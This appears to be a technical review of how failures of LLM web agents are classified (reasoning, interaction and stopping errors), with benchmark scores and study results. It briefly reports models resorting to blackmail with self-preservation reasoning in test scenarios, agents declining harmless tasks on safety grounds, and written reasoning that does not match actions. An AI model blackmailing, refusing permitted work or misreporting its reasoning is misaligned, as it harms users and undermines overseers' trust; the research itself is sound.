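# Reasoning errors and interaction errors in LLM web agents: how failures are classified and measured

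## How a web agent works and the two ways it goes wrong

A web agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that reads web pages and issues browser actions to complete a task. A user writes an instruction in ordinary language ("find the cheapest direct flight on Friday"), and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until it has an answer or has changed something on the site. Researchers usually test agents on a fixed set of tasks and report the percentage that succeed, which does not show why the other runs failed. An agent may choose the wrong flight, or it may choose the right one and then fail to get the booking form to accept it. These failures need different fixes, since making the agent click more accurately will not stop it from misreading the instruction.

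### The loop

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, wrote the process down formally. The agent starts with an instruction $i$. At step $t$ it has the current view of the page, $o_t$, and the history of its earlier views and actions. From these it produces one action, $a_t$. The browser carries out the action, the site moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new view. Writing $\pi$ for the agent and $\mathcal{T}$ for the site's own behaviour:

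$$a_t = \pi(i,\, o_t,\, a_1^{t-1},\, o_1^{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent never sees the state itself, which includes things like the contents of the shop's database. It sees only a page, which can come in several forms. One is the raw HTML, the nested tree of elements from which the browser builds the page. HTML is complete but long. Another is the accessibility tree, a subset of the HTML that keeps the elements that matter for displaying the page and gives each one's role (such as a link), text and properties. A third is a screenshot. Some agents get more than one of these. To save space in the model's input, the software may also show only the part of the page that fits on the screen, and the agent then has to scroll to find the rest.

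The actions imitate a keyboard and mouse. In WebArena an agent can click, hover, type, press a key combination or scroll. It can also open, close and switch tabs, go to an address, and move back and forward. The agent also has to indicate which element it means. Turning an intended step into an action on the right page element is called grounding. This is fairly easy with an accessibility tree, because every element has a number. If the "Add to Cart" button is number 1582, the agent clicks 1582. An agent that works from screenshots gives coordinates instead, so it can choose the right button and still click just outside it.

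The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished, sends its answer to the user, or uses up its action budget, the maximum number of actions allowed per task. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, allows 50 browser actions. Other researchers allow 15 or 25.

The harness is all the software in the loop apart from the model. It determines how a page is presented to the model, which actions the model can issue, how the prompt is worded, and how much history the model receives.

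### What a trajectory records

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and messages in one run. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) kept unusually full trajectories in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. For every step, they stored the instruction, the current URL, a simplified text version of the page, the chosen action, whether the browser executed it, screenshots from before and after, and the final response.

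An evaluator (a rule, a model or a person) then uses all this to decide whether the agent passed or failed. In WebArena, if the task is a question, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. If the task is to change something, a small program inspects the site. For example, when the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program checks that the latest post is in the right forum and contains the right words.

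Most of the trajectory plays no part in that verdict. Gan and colleagues point out that a binary score cannot separate an agent that never reaches the relevant page from one that completes most of the requirements, or from one that finds the right answer and writes it in the wrong format. They therefore also measured progress, by splitting each task into checkable subgoals and computing, after every step, the share of them that the record confirms:

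$$\text{progress after step } t = \frac{\text{number of subgoals confirmed after step } t}{\text{number of subgoals in the task}}$$

Each subgoal normally has equal weight, and a subgoal with missing or ambiguous evidence counts as incomplete. A run that completes two of three subgoals and then stops has a progress of 0.67 and a score of zero. Progress can also fall, for instance when the agent overwrites a form field it had filled in correctly.

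Averaging over many tasks does not recover the lost detail. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of the same agent on the same tasks can have nearly the same success rate but different outcomes on a meaningful fraction of the individual tasks, partly because pages load slowly or servers return errors in one run but not the other.

### Where researchers test agents, and the current scores

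WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites that imitate a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system, and it also provides a map and other tools. WebArena-Lite uses 165 of those tasks to make repeated testing cheaper. WebVoyager uses 15 live websites. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built it for *An Illusion of Progress?* because they found WebVoyager too easy. An agent that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample and 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample. Researchers can reset a self-hosted site to the same starting point before each run. Live sites are more realistic but change from week to week.

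The scores below are all from 2026. The model developers' figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February). *RMSWeb* (2026) describes a training method for smaller web agents. WebArena-Verified is a re-audited release of WebArena with repaired tasks and scoring.

| Benchmark | Model and harness | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
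| WebArena | Claude Opus 4.6; one model, general prompts, browser tools using screenshots and page structure | 68.0% | Anthropic |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-5.4; screenshots and page structure | 67.3% | OpenAI |
| WebArena-Lite | GPT-5.5; added memory module and written guidance, 25 actions | 30.9% | Gan and colleagues |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4; screenshots only | 92.8% | OpenAI |
| Online-Mind2Web | RMSWeb's 32-billion-parameter model; its developers' own harness | 68.1% | *RMSWeb* |
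| WebArena-Pro | GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 62.3% each | Kerboua and colleagues |

The WebArena-Lite score is less than half of either score above it, even though GPT-5.5 is a later model than GPT-5.4 and the tasks are a subset of WebArena's. Scoring explains part of the gap, since the success rate rose from 30.9% to 38.2% when people reviewed the failed runs. The rest presumably comes from the harness, the tight action budget and the choice of tasks, though nobody has run a comparison that would separate their effects.

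Running the same model in two harnesses gives cleaner evidence of how much the harness matters. In WebArena-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 48.0% of tasks in OpenCode, a harness built for coding agents, and 30.3% in GenericAgent, a simpler one that asks for some reasoning and one action at each step. The comparison is imperfect because the GenericAgent version took in audio and video directly, while the OpenCode version relied on transcripts and still frames. But on the 221 tasks with neither audio nor video, the gap was wider, at 47.5% against 26.2%. Kerboua and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to the harness or the model alone, because the set-ups also differ in their tools and in how much computation they use.

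Older models show the same spread on Online-Mind2Web. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 36.67% in the *SeeAct* harness, according to Princeton's HAL leaderboard, and 61.0% in Browserbase's harness, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you*. *RMSWeb* cites 67.7% from a third set-up. *WebPageBench* (2026) compared 24 model-harness pairs and found that the ranking of the harnesses depended on the model, so there is no one best harness to standardise on.

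An agent's score also depends on the judge that decides whether it completed each task. Browser Use, a company that sells a browser agent, says in *Online-Mind2Web benchmark* that it replaced the benchmark's screenshot-based judge with its own. Its results page, *Online-Mind2Web*, lists 291 of 300 tasks passed. Anthropic changed the language model in WebArena's grader and rewrote the grader's prompt. It also lists a score of 74.3% for WebTactix, a system of several cooperating agents, but says that figure isn't directly comparable with its own.

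Two later publications from the developers omit these benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, but no success rate for WebArena or Online-Mind2Web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on OSWorld 2.0 but none on WebArena.

### Two questions about a step

To find out why a run failed, someone has to go back to the trajectory and look at the steps. Two questions sort most of what they will find:

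1. Was the intended step right, given the instruction and what the page showed?
2. Did the action have its intended effect on the page?

A step can be "right" without being the shortest way to the goal, and a harmless look at the wrong menu is not an error. The "intended" step is the one the model's output describes, in its written reasoning or in the action itself. The term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

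Take the instruction "find a hotel under 150 dollars for 3 to 5 March and save it", on a booking site with a pop-up calendar, a price filter and a heart icon for saving. The agent is setting the dates:

| | The action had its intended effect | The action did not have its intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| The intended step was right | No error. The agent picks 3 to 5 March, and the search box shows those dates. | Interaction error. The agent picks 3 to 5 March, but the calendar closes and the old dates stay. |
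| The intended step was wrong | Reasoning error. The agent picks 3 to 6 March, and the search box shows exactly that. | Reasoning error, plus a failed action. The agent picks 3 to 6 March, and the calendar does not respond. |

In the bottom right cell, the agent would have entered the wrong dates even if the calendar had worked. The step counts as a reasoning error because an interaction error requires the intended step to be right.

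Now suppose the agent gets the dates right, filters by price, opens a suitable hotel at 140 dollars, reports the name to the user and stops without pressing the heart. Stopping is an action, and it worked, because the run ended. But the agent was wrong to treat the task as finished, so the step belongs in the bottom left cell. A reasoning error about whether the task is finished, unfinished or impossible is called a stopping error.

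The final page often doesn't show whether the agent made a reasoning error or an interaction error. Suppose the correct check-out date is 5 March, but the search box ends up showing 3 to 6 March. The agent made a reasoning error if the model wrote that it would select the 6th, and an interaction error if the model wrote that it would select the 5th but its click landed one square to the right. The screenshot after the click is the same in both cases, so only the model's own account of what it was doing can distinguish them. Some products don't show this account. Xue and colleagues give OpenAI's Operator as an example of an agent without visible intermediate thoughts.

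A run can also contain both types of error. For example, the calendar doesn't register a correct click (interaction error), and the agent then searches with the old dates even though the search box clearly shows them (reasoning error). Each step has a clear label, but a study that allows only one label per run needs a further rule for choosing it.

The table does not cover runs that fail for reasons external to the agent, such as when the booking site is down, no hotel under 150 dollars exists, or the evaluator rejects a correct result.

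The two questions are a working definition, and published taxonomies use different terms. One of Gan and colleagues' tools comes close to the second question. After every action, it records the intended effect, the observed result, and a verdict of yes, partial or no. But they label failures using 16 categories, which cover navigation, information gathering, action execution, stopping and answering. Some of these are easy to translate into our terms. Choosing a wrong value is a reasoning error, and a click that leaves the page unchanged is usually an interaction error. Other categories describe the agent's visible behaviour without identifying the cause. For example, an agent that scrolls up and down the same list of hotels may have failed to recognise the one it needs, or the list may never have finished loading.

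## Reasoning errors: misread tasks, missed conditions and wrong choices

An agent makes a reasoning error when it decides on a wrong step even though the instruction and the page gave it enough information to choose a right one. For example, an agent that recommends the wrong hotel may have misunderstood the request, forgotten the price limit, confused two hotels with similar names, searched in the wrong place, or misread the right page.

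### Five kinds of reasoning error

An agent that misreads the goal may do good work on the wrong task. In *WebDS*, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks on the web, Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that had to find a specific figure for the growth in publications (30%) but wrote about general research trends instead. Other agents produced an analysis when the user wanted an action, or the reverse.

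Agents also make a narrower mistake, in which they look for the right kind of thing but drop or change one of the user's conditions. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but the agent's list included one Honda in Wisconsin and another in California. Kerboua and colleagues report an agent that built the right table of product ratings but filtered it for gadgets instead of electronics.

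An agent can also choose a similar but wrong item. One WebDS agent needed the American Public Transportation Association and went to the American Physical Therapy Association, which has the same initials. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, separates choosing an entirely wrong product from silently swapping an unavailable product for a similar one. An agent that makes a silent swap has already recognised the right product, so making it better at telling products apart would not prevent the swap.

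An agent plans a wrong route when it looks for the right thing in the wrong place or in the wrong way. A WebDS agent could not get an artist's release count from MusicBrainz, a music database, so it took a total from Wikipedia, which counts only unique releases. Kerboua and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked to summarise a support ticket on a new page in a notes application, spent all 50 of its actions in the ticketing application. *AgentRx* (2026) distinguishes forming a wrong plan from departing from a correct one, which is useful for classifying a run that starts well and then goes wrong.

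Route errors are easy to overcount. In *GTA* (2026), a study of long web tasks, the agent did not reach all the pages it needed in 90 of 100 sampled failures. Some agents misread what a link was for, and many typed vague queries into a site's search box when they could have followed its links. But an agent can also miss a page because a link does not respond, so the 90% may include failures that were not caused by bad planning.

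Finally, an agent can misuse evidence it has already seen. One WebDS agent opened a document that reported a 12% bias in generative AI but left the figure out of its answer. In *WebXSkill* (2026), the most common failure was completing the workflow correctly and then reporting a wrong answer. *WebNavigator* (2026) classifies 58.7% of its failures as "execution failure", where the agent reaches the right page but then gives a wrong answer, misses a condition or misjudges whether it has finished. Despite its name, this category mostly covers reasoning errors.

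The five kinds overlap, and one run can contain several. An agent may search repeatedly for the wrong person, use up its action budget, and never send the required message.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

The definition requires that the page and the instruction gave the agent what it needed, which is hard to judge when the agent never looked. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete a payment card across several applications but deletes it in one and never checks the others. Nothing on its screen showed the remaining copies, but the instruction gave it a reason to look for them and the applications gave it a way to do so. Failing to check was therefore still a reasoning error.

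Jiang and colleagues also estimated how often agents overlook information they have and how often they fail to gather information they need. They took 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from the AppWorld benchmark, where agents operate everyday applications through code, and 30 from the ALFWorld benchmark, where agents do household tasks in a text-based world.

| | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Information already seen but overlooked | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
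| Information never gathered | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Other causes | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Neither benchmark uses a browser, and the samples are small. The ALFWorld figure also comes from a script with a crude rule that counted a run as "overlooked" whenever the agent saw the required objects but never picked one up. Still, the results suggest that giving agents more information would solve only part of the problem.

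Misperception is also hard to classify. *OSReward* (2026) reserves "reasoning-and-planning errors" for agents that perceive the screen correctly and then plan badly. It has separate categories for perception errors, such as misreading text or missing an error message, and for memory errors, such as contradicting something the agent learned earlier. Under the definition used here, both are usually reasoning errors, because the agent had the information and still intended a wrong step. The exception is an agent whose harness supplied only text when the information was in an image, because that agent never received the information.

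Some controls stay hidden until the user takes another action, like a delete button that appears only when the pointer rests on a row. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that work from screenshots, puts these cases in their own category. An agent that misses the button intends a wrong step, but the button wasn't visible when it chose that step. This is a reasoning error only if something visible hinted at the button. Otherwise, the division into reasoning and interaction errors doesn't cover it.

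### Operator's errors on Online-Mind2Web

In a 2025 paper, Xue and colleagues tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, had people judge every run, and sorted the failures by hand into five categories. They gave a detailed breakdown of failures for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, because it had the highest success rate of the six, 61.3%.

| Category | What it covers | Share of Operator's errors |
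|---|---|---|
| Filter and sorting | Applying a wrong filter or sort order, or failing to apply one | 57.7% |
| Navigation | Departing from the intended sequence of pages | 19.6% |
| Incomplete steps | Leaving out a critical step, such as pressing "Submit" | Part of the remaining 22.7% |
| Misunderstanding | Failing to grasp the main goal | Part of the remaining 22.7% |
| Other | Rare or unclassified failures | Part of the remaining 22.7% |

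Operator had particular trouble with numerical and date limits. When asked to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012. It also missed unusual site features that some tasks required.

The filter share is high partly because Operator used the site's filters, which gave it more chances to set them wrongly. Other agents tended to put the whole request into one search query.

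The benchmark also requires exact filters. Under the instructions for its automatic judge, a filter of 0 to 200 dollars fails if the user asked for 25 to 200, and a filter for 2000 to 2014 fails if the user asked for cars from before 2015. Typing all the conditions into a search box also fails, because the results may not satisfy them. People rather than this judge decided which of Operator's runs had failed, but the instructions show what the benchmark's designers meant by a correct filter. The share of failures attributed to filters would probably be lower on a benchmark that checked only whether the agent found a suitable car.

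These shares are out of date because they describe an agent from early 2025, and newer agents score far higher on the same benchmark. Kerboua and colleagues still used the category in November 2026, under the label "filter, sort, or exact-constraint error".

### Seven themes in WebDS

WebDS tasks involve much more reading and calculation. An agent might have to find a dataset on a government site, compute a statistic from it and post the result on a forum. The benchmark has 870 tasks on 29 websites. Hsu and colleagues labelled 764 failed trajectories by hand and sorted them into seven themes. The last column of the table below gives the nearest equivalents among the errors defined so far.

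| Theme | Count | Share | What it covers | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 309 | 40.2% | Misreading, omitting or inventing facts although the right information was available during the run | Misused evidence; sometimes a similar but wrong source |
| Query interpretation | 221 | 28.8% | Misunderstanding the request or answering only part of it | Misread goal; dropped condition |
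| Effort allocation | 97 | 12.6% | Too little or too much work for the task, or giving up on a difficult source | Wrong route; stopping error |
| Failed repetition | 49 | 6.4% | Repeating something that has already failed | Unclear without the steps |
| Other | 42 | 5.5% | Formatting problems and mixed cases | None |
| Navigation | 34 | 4.4% | Reaching the wrong organisation, dataset or section | Similar but wrong item; wrong route |
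| Interface feedback | 16 | 2.1% | Failing to notice whether an action worked | Interaction error, then a false belief about the page |

The counts add up to 768, four more than the stated total, and the percentages match 768. The difference is too small to matter.

Which agents produced these failures is a bigger question. Hsu and colleagues say that the runs came from more than one model, but do not say which models or in what proportions. The agents they tested on the benchmark were:

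| Agent | Page representation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B, in WebArena's basic harness | Accessibility tree | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in the same harness | Full-page screenshots added | 0.2% |
| AgentOccam | Its standard WebArena settings | 4.8% |
| Browser Use with Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 | Page structure, page content and screenshots | 12.9% to 22.2% |

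These set-ups make interaction errors less likely than usual. Agents that select elements by number cannot click a few pixels off target. Browser Use's default method of finding clickable elements missed important links, so Hsu and colleagues replaced it with one that gave every link a number. They also added tools for loading and analysing data files. The 2.1% for interface feedback therefore comes from agents whose set-up made much of the clicking easy, on tasks that mostly involve finding and interpreting data.

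Hsu and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck is turning reasoning into interaction with the page, not the model's ability. They cite frequent interface failures, but in their own labels, interface feedback, failed repetition and navigation together make up 12.9% of failures, against 69.0% for groundedness and query interpretation. They also cite Browser Use doing slightly better with Qwen2.5-72B than with GPT-4o, but the gap in success rate is tiny (13.2% against 12.9%). Switching to GPT-5.1 raised the success rate to 22.2%, so the model evidently does matter.

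The smaller themes are also hard to tell apart. For instance, the examples of an interface feedback error and of failed repetition sound nearly identical. In the first, an agent repeatedly tried to set a search field to "Abstract", but the site did not register the change. In the second, another agent repeated a filtered search for dozens of steps after the page had shown that the filter was not working.

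### What an unset filter can mean

Suppose the task is to find a hotel under 150 dollars, and the run ends on a list of results with no price filter. This is a filter and sorting error under the Online-Mind2Web scheme. The label identifies where the error appeared, so it is the same whether the agent forgot the price limit or dragged the price slider five times without getting it to move.

Operator's documented mistakes with filters seem to include both reasoning errors and interaction errors. The wrong range of model years looks like a reasoning error, although a slip in a drop-down menu could have had the same result. On a flight-tracking site, Operator failed to set a time slider to arrivals between 8 and 11 p.m., which looks more like an interaction error. On a clothing site, it meant to select black blazers but clicked blue, a grounding mistake that it noticed and corrected. The benchmark's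 automatic judge does not separate these causes. Under one of its rules, any run with a "missing selection, missing confirmation, or no visible effect in results" fails.

Three pieces of evidence from the trajectory can usually show whether a failure was a reasoning error or an interaction error: the intention the model wrote down, the action it attempted, and how the page changed.

| Written intention | Attempted action | Page afterwards | Diagnosis |
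|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of price at any step | None involving price | No price filter | Reasoning error: dropped condition |
| Set the maximum to 200 dollars | Drags the slider to 200 | Maximum is 200 | Reasoning error: changed condition |
| Set the maximum to 150 dollars | Drags the slider to 150 | Slider has not moved | Interaction error |
| Set the maximum to 150 dollars | Clicks the "free parking" box beside the slider | Parking filter is on, no price filter | Interaction error: wrong element |
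| "The price filter is now set", after the slider failed to move | Opens a hotel | Hotel costs 210 dollars | Reasoning error, following an interaction error |

The first row is uncertain because an agent that never touches the price filter may have forgotten the limit, or may have looked for a filter and missed it further down the page. An agent's written reasoning would normally show which happened, but Operator showed none, so Xue and colleagues had only its screenshots and short descriptions of its actions. The best-known figure for filter errors therefore comes from an agent for which the table's first column was largely missing.

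More specific labels, such as the separate ones that Gan and colleagues use for wrong values and ineffective clicks, avoid part of the problem.

### How far to trust a written intention

All of this assumes that what the model writes before an action is a good guide to the action. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested that assumption on agents that operate phones. For each step they had a reference action, the agent's written reasoning and the action it took. A second model read the reasoning, together with the screenshot and the history, and predicted which action the reasoning implied. They then computed two rates:

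$$\text{execution gap} = \frac{\text{steps where the reasoning implies the right action but the agent takes a wrong one}}{\text{all steps}}$$

$$\text{reasoning gap} = \frac{\text{steps where the agent takes the right action but the reasoning implies a wrong one}}{\text{all steps}}$$

The execution gap was the larger of the two in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. It shrank as models grew, but even a model with 72 billion parameters had a gap above 10% on one dataset. The method may overstate the problem, because the second model had the screenshot and may sometimes have inferred the right action from it when the reasoning was vague. But Dong and colleagues compared the second model's judgments with human annotators' and found high accuracy.

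The reasoning gap makes failures harder to label. Suppose a user asks for a maximum of 150 dollars, and the agent writes that it will set 200 but then sets 150. Someone who reads only the agent's text would record an error, even though the page is correct. Dong and colleagues attribute such cases to shortcuts learned during training, in which the models associate a familiar screen with an action more or less independently of what they write.

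Newer agents still have the same problem. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a phone agent reasoning that ends in a decision to tap a visible "+" button, but the agent launches an application instead. Their baseline agent's action matched its written plan in 83.71% of the steps they could check on one benchmark. Training aimed at this mismatch raised the figure to 89.74%. Under the two-question test, the failed tap is an interaction error, even though nothing was wrong with the page and a better-designed button would not have helped.

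The written reasoning can still influence which action the model chooses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to, depending on where the text was cut, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action originally chosen for the prompt. The reasoning had less influence once the model already strongly favoured an action, so a sentence written just before a click may only report a choice that the model had effectively made.

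A model's stated reasons deserve more suspicion than its stated steps. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) regenerated a model's reasoning many times to test whether its behaviour changed when a particular idea was absent. In test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation read like the motive but had little causal effect on whether the model blackmailed.

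To classify a filter error, an annotator needs to know only which value the agent said it would set, not why. But if the agent writes that it will set 150 dollars and then selects 200, it may have made the right decision and carried it out badly, or the written step may never have controlled the action. An annotator who labels this an interaction error is assuming the first explanation.

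## Stopping errors: ending too early, too late or on a false belief

After every action, a web agent has to decide whether to take another one or stop. It makes a stopping error when it misjudges whether the task is finished, unfinished or impossible. There are four main cases, illustrated here with the earlier task of finding a hotel under 150 dollars for 3 to 5 March and saving it:

| Case | What the agent does | What it wrongly assumes |
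|---|---|---|
| Answering before the evidence is in | Names a hotel at 140 dollars without checking that it has a room on those dates | The task is finished |
| Declaring a feasible task impossible | Sees only expensive hotels on the first page of results and reports that none costs under 150 dollars | Nobody could do the task |
| Continuing after the task is done | Saves the hotel, then presses the heart again to make sure, which removes it | The task is unfinished |
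| Giving up | Clicks the calendar twice without effect and stops, although typing the dates would have worked | Nothing else is worth trying |

An agent that gives up need not claim anything about the hotels. It just leaves the work unfinished, and it may say so.

In all four cases, the agent's last action worked. The stop command ended the run, and the second press on the heart undid the first. More accurate clicking would not have corrected the belief that no cheap hotel exists. An interaction error can still contribute to a stopping error, as when the calendar did not respond and the agent then decided to stop. That decision was a separate error only because the agent had another way to enter the dates. If the site had blocked every route, the agent would have been right to stop and say so.

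*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a formal definition of continuing too long, which it calls a "termination miss". Let $N_{output}$ be the final answers in a run's record and $N_{post}$ the agent's steps after a final answer. A termination miss occurs when

$$\exists\, n_f \in N_{output} : |N_{post}| > 0 \,\wedge\, \text{continued}(n_f, N_{post})$$

where a rule or a model judges whether the agent really continued. This works for tasks that end in a written answer. It would miss the agent that pressed the heart twice, because that agent had finished the task on the page without having answered yet.

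An agent that continues after finishing its task wastes actions and can undo its work. *Termination Lag* (2026) studies coding agents, which solve tasks early but stop late, and cites research in which later edits destroyed a correct fix. On websites, an agent can also lose the requested state by continuing, so Gan and colleagues separately record whether a run reached that state before it stopped.

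The label "early stop" doesn't reliably identify any of the four cases. In *GTA* it means answering on partial evidence, and it covers 40 of the 100 sampled failures. At least 30 of those 40 must also be among the 90 failures in which the agent did not reach every page it needed. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), an early stop is a run that the harness, rather than the agent, ended because the agent had used its 30 steps, repeated itself or issued invalid commands.

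### One sentence in a prompt

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list. The correct response is "N/A". In 2023, Zhou and colleagues therefore included a sentence in the prompt telling agents to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible. With that hint, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues then deleted the sentence and ran the tasks again. These are the success rates for agents that reasoned step by step:

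| Model | Hint in the prompt | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 8.63% | 77.78% | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | No | 13.02% | 44.44% | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 6.44% | 58.33% | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.06% | 8.33% | 6.16% |

The percentages imply 776 feasible tasks and 36 impossible ones. Without the hint, GPT-4 solved 34 more feasible tasks and recognised 12 fewer impossible ones, while GPT-3.5 solved three fewer feasible tasks and recognised 18 fewer impossible ones. The hint therefore lowered GPT-4's overall score and raised GPT-3.5's.

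Whether the hint is worth having also depends on the mix of tasks. If a share $q$ of the tasks is impossible, GPT-4 does equally well with and without it when

$$77.78q + 8.63(1-q) = 44.44q + 13.02(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.12$. In WebArena, $q$ is about 0.04. On a benchmark with three times as many impossible tasks, the same sentence would have looked like an improvement.

The model, websites and tasks stayed the same, so the prompt caused much of the change. GPT-4's false verdicts are still reasoning errors, because it declared some tasks impossible that it could have completed. But someone who read only the trajectories would have blamed the model, when the easiest fix was to delete a sentence from the prompt. The label "agent error" doesn't specify which part of the agent to change.

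The experiment also shows that fixing a stopping error may add few successes. GPT-4 wrongly called about 426 feasible tasks impossible, but deleting the hint produced a net gain of only 34 tasks. Most of the tasks it had abandoned were presumably too hard for it anyway. Current agents solve around two thirds of WebArena, so the 54.9% figure is now useful mainly as evidence of how prompts affect agents.

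### Training an agent to stop

Training can have a similar effect. The agent in *Back to Basics* (2026) practised on short episodes, each containing only one or two basic skills, and then stopped early on whole tasks. Its median run fell from 40 steps to 8 on WebArena-Lite, and from 100 to 14 on Online-Mind2Web. The "done" step at the end of every training episode seemed the likely cause. An agent trained without those steps no longer quit early, and used its whole 40-action budget in 96% of WebArena-Lite runs. But it still could not chain its skills into a whole task, and its success rate was 22.5%, against 20.3% with the "done" steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.44$).

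*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes an agent that learned to finish more often. Its benchmark, Parallel WebBench, asks for several related facts scattered over different pages, such as every item in a series. The agents search and read through text tools and don't operate page controls, so most of the interaction errors seen in a browser cannot occur. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train WebExplorer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 150 held-out questions with up to 16 rounds of tool use each. The best version raised completion, the share of runs that end in a readable answer, from 50.7% to 96.0%. The share of fully correct answers rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%. In numbers of runs:

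| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answer | 33 | 50 |
| Wrong or incomplete answer | 43 | 94 |
| No readable answer | 74 | 6 |

After training, the agent gave 17 more correct answers but more than twice as many wrong ones. The share of its answers that were fully correct fell from 43% to 35%.

The reward helps to explain this, because it gave points for the right format and productive use of tools as well as for correctness. In one run an entirely wrong answer earned 0.8, and giving no answer would have scored worse. On a question about an animated series, two of the trained agents found two of the seven items, stopped after five and seven rounds, and earned 1.58. Agents rarely reached their limits. The median run used 7 or 8 of the 16 rounds, and quadrupling the amount of text the best agent could take in raised completion to 99.3% while fully correct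 answers slipped to 32.0%.

The paper counts an answer as premature if the agent gives it before using half its rounds and recovers less than 60% of the required facts, while scoring well on format and tool use. By this rule, premature answers rose from 14% of failures before training to 39% after. Much of the rise came from the trained agent answering far more often, because a run with no answer cannot be counted as premature. Among wrong answers, the premature share changed little, from 37% (16 of 43) to 41% (39 of 94).

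The rule also depends on the round limit. A run that ends after five rounds with two of seven facts counts as premature if the limit is 16 rounds, but not if it is eight.

### How runs end on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. All eight used the same harness, which blocks the final request so that nobody receives an unwanted order. There was no limit on the number of actions. A run ended when the harness caught the final request, when the agent ended the run, after five minutes without an action, or after 30 minutes in total. A few runs ended in a crash or unexpected error.

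Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, 33.3%. Three other models ended their runs in strikingly different ways:

| Model | Success rate | Common ending | Runs, out of 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | Five minutes without an action | 131 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | The agent ended the run | 85 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | The 30-minute limit | 69 |

These codes record how a run ended but not why. An agent that stops responding because it thinks it has finished gets the same code as one that is stuck at a robot check. A model that reaches the time limit may be looping or just slow. GPT-5.4's exits look most like stopping errors, since its median run had only four tool calls and no web requests, which means it never loaded a page in at least half of its runs. Some of those exits may be refusals, because Zhang and colleagues report that agents declined harmless tasks on safety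 grounds. An agent can refuse a task without falsely believing that it is impossible.

Short runs suggest failure for GPT-5.4, but not for every model. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones, and Gemini 3 Flash made 45 and 74. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many failures come from unproductive retries rather than too little exploration. But these medians leave out runs that never got started. The median across all 153 Sonnet runs was 61 calls, lower than both of its other medians, so the omitted runs must have pulled it down. Sonnet's failed runs, however, took less time than its successful ones, with a median of 540 seconds compared with 698.

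Many agents also reached the final confirmation step but never submitted, a common failure for six of the eight models. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation and count 7 of 26 sampled Sonnet failures as examples. The prompt authorised every action and told the agent not to ask for confirmation, so a lack of permission is not an obvious explanation.

One of the seven is a doubtful example. Sonnet had put two skincare products in the cart and was typing the street address when the record broke off in the middle of a word, less than three minutes into the run. An agent would be unlikely to choose to stop there. Zhang and colleagues also note that a preliminary request with empty address fields had triggered the check for the final request. Detecting the final request is one of the events that end a run, so the harness may well have stopped the agent.

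A better example of giving up comes from a task to create a poll with four meeting times on Doodle, a scheduling site. GPT-5.4 could not select times in the calendar. It tried about a dozen workarounds in JavaScript, then stopped and offered to use a different site. Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 all completed the task in the same harness, and Qwen did it in about four and a half minutes by switching to the month view. GPT-5.4 was therefore wrong to treat a real difficulty with the page as impossible to overcome. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem on the same task, sending invalid commands in 125 of its 163 turns without ever giving up.

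### Sorting failures by length and partial score

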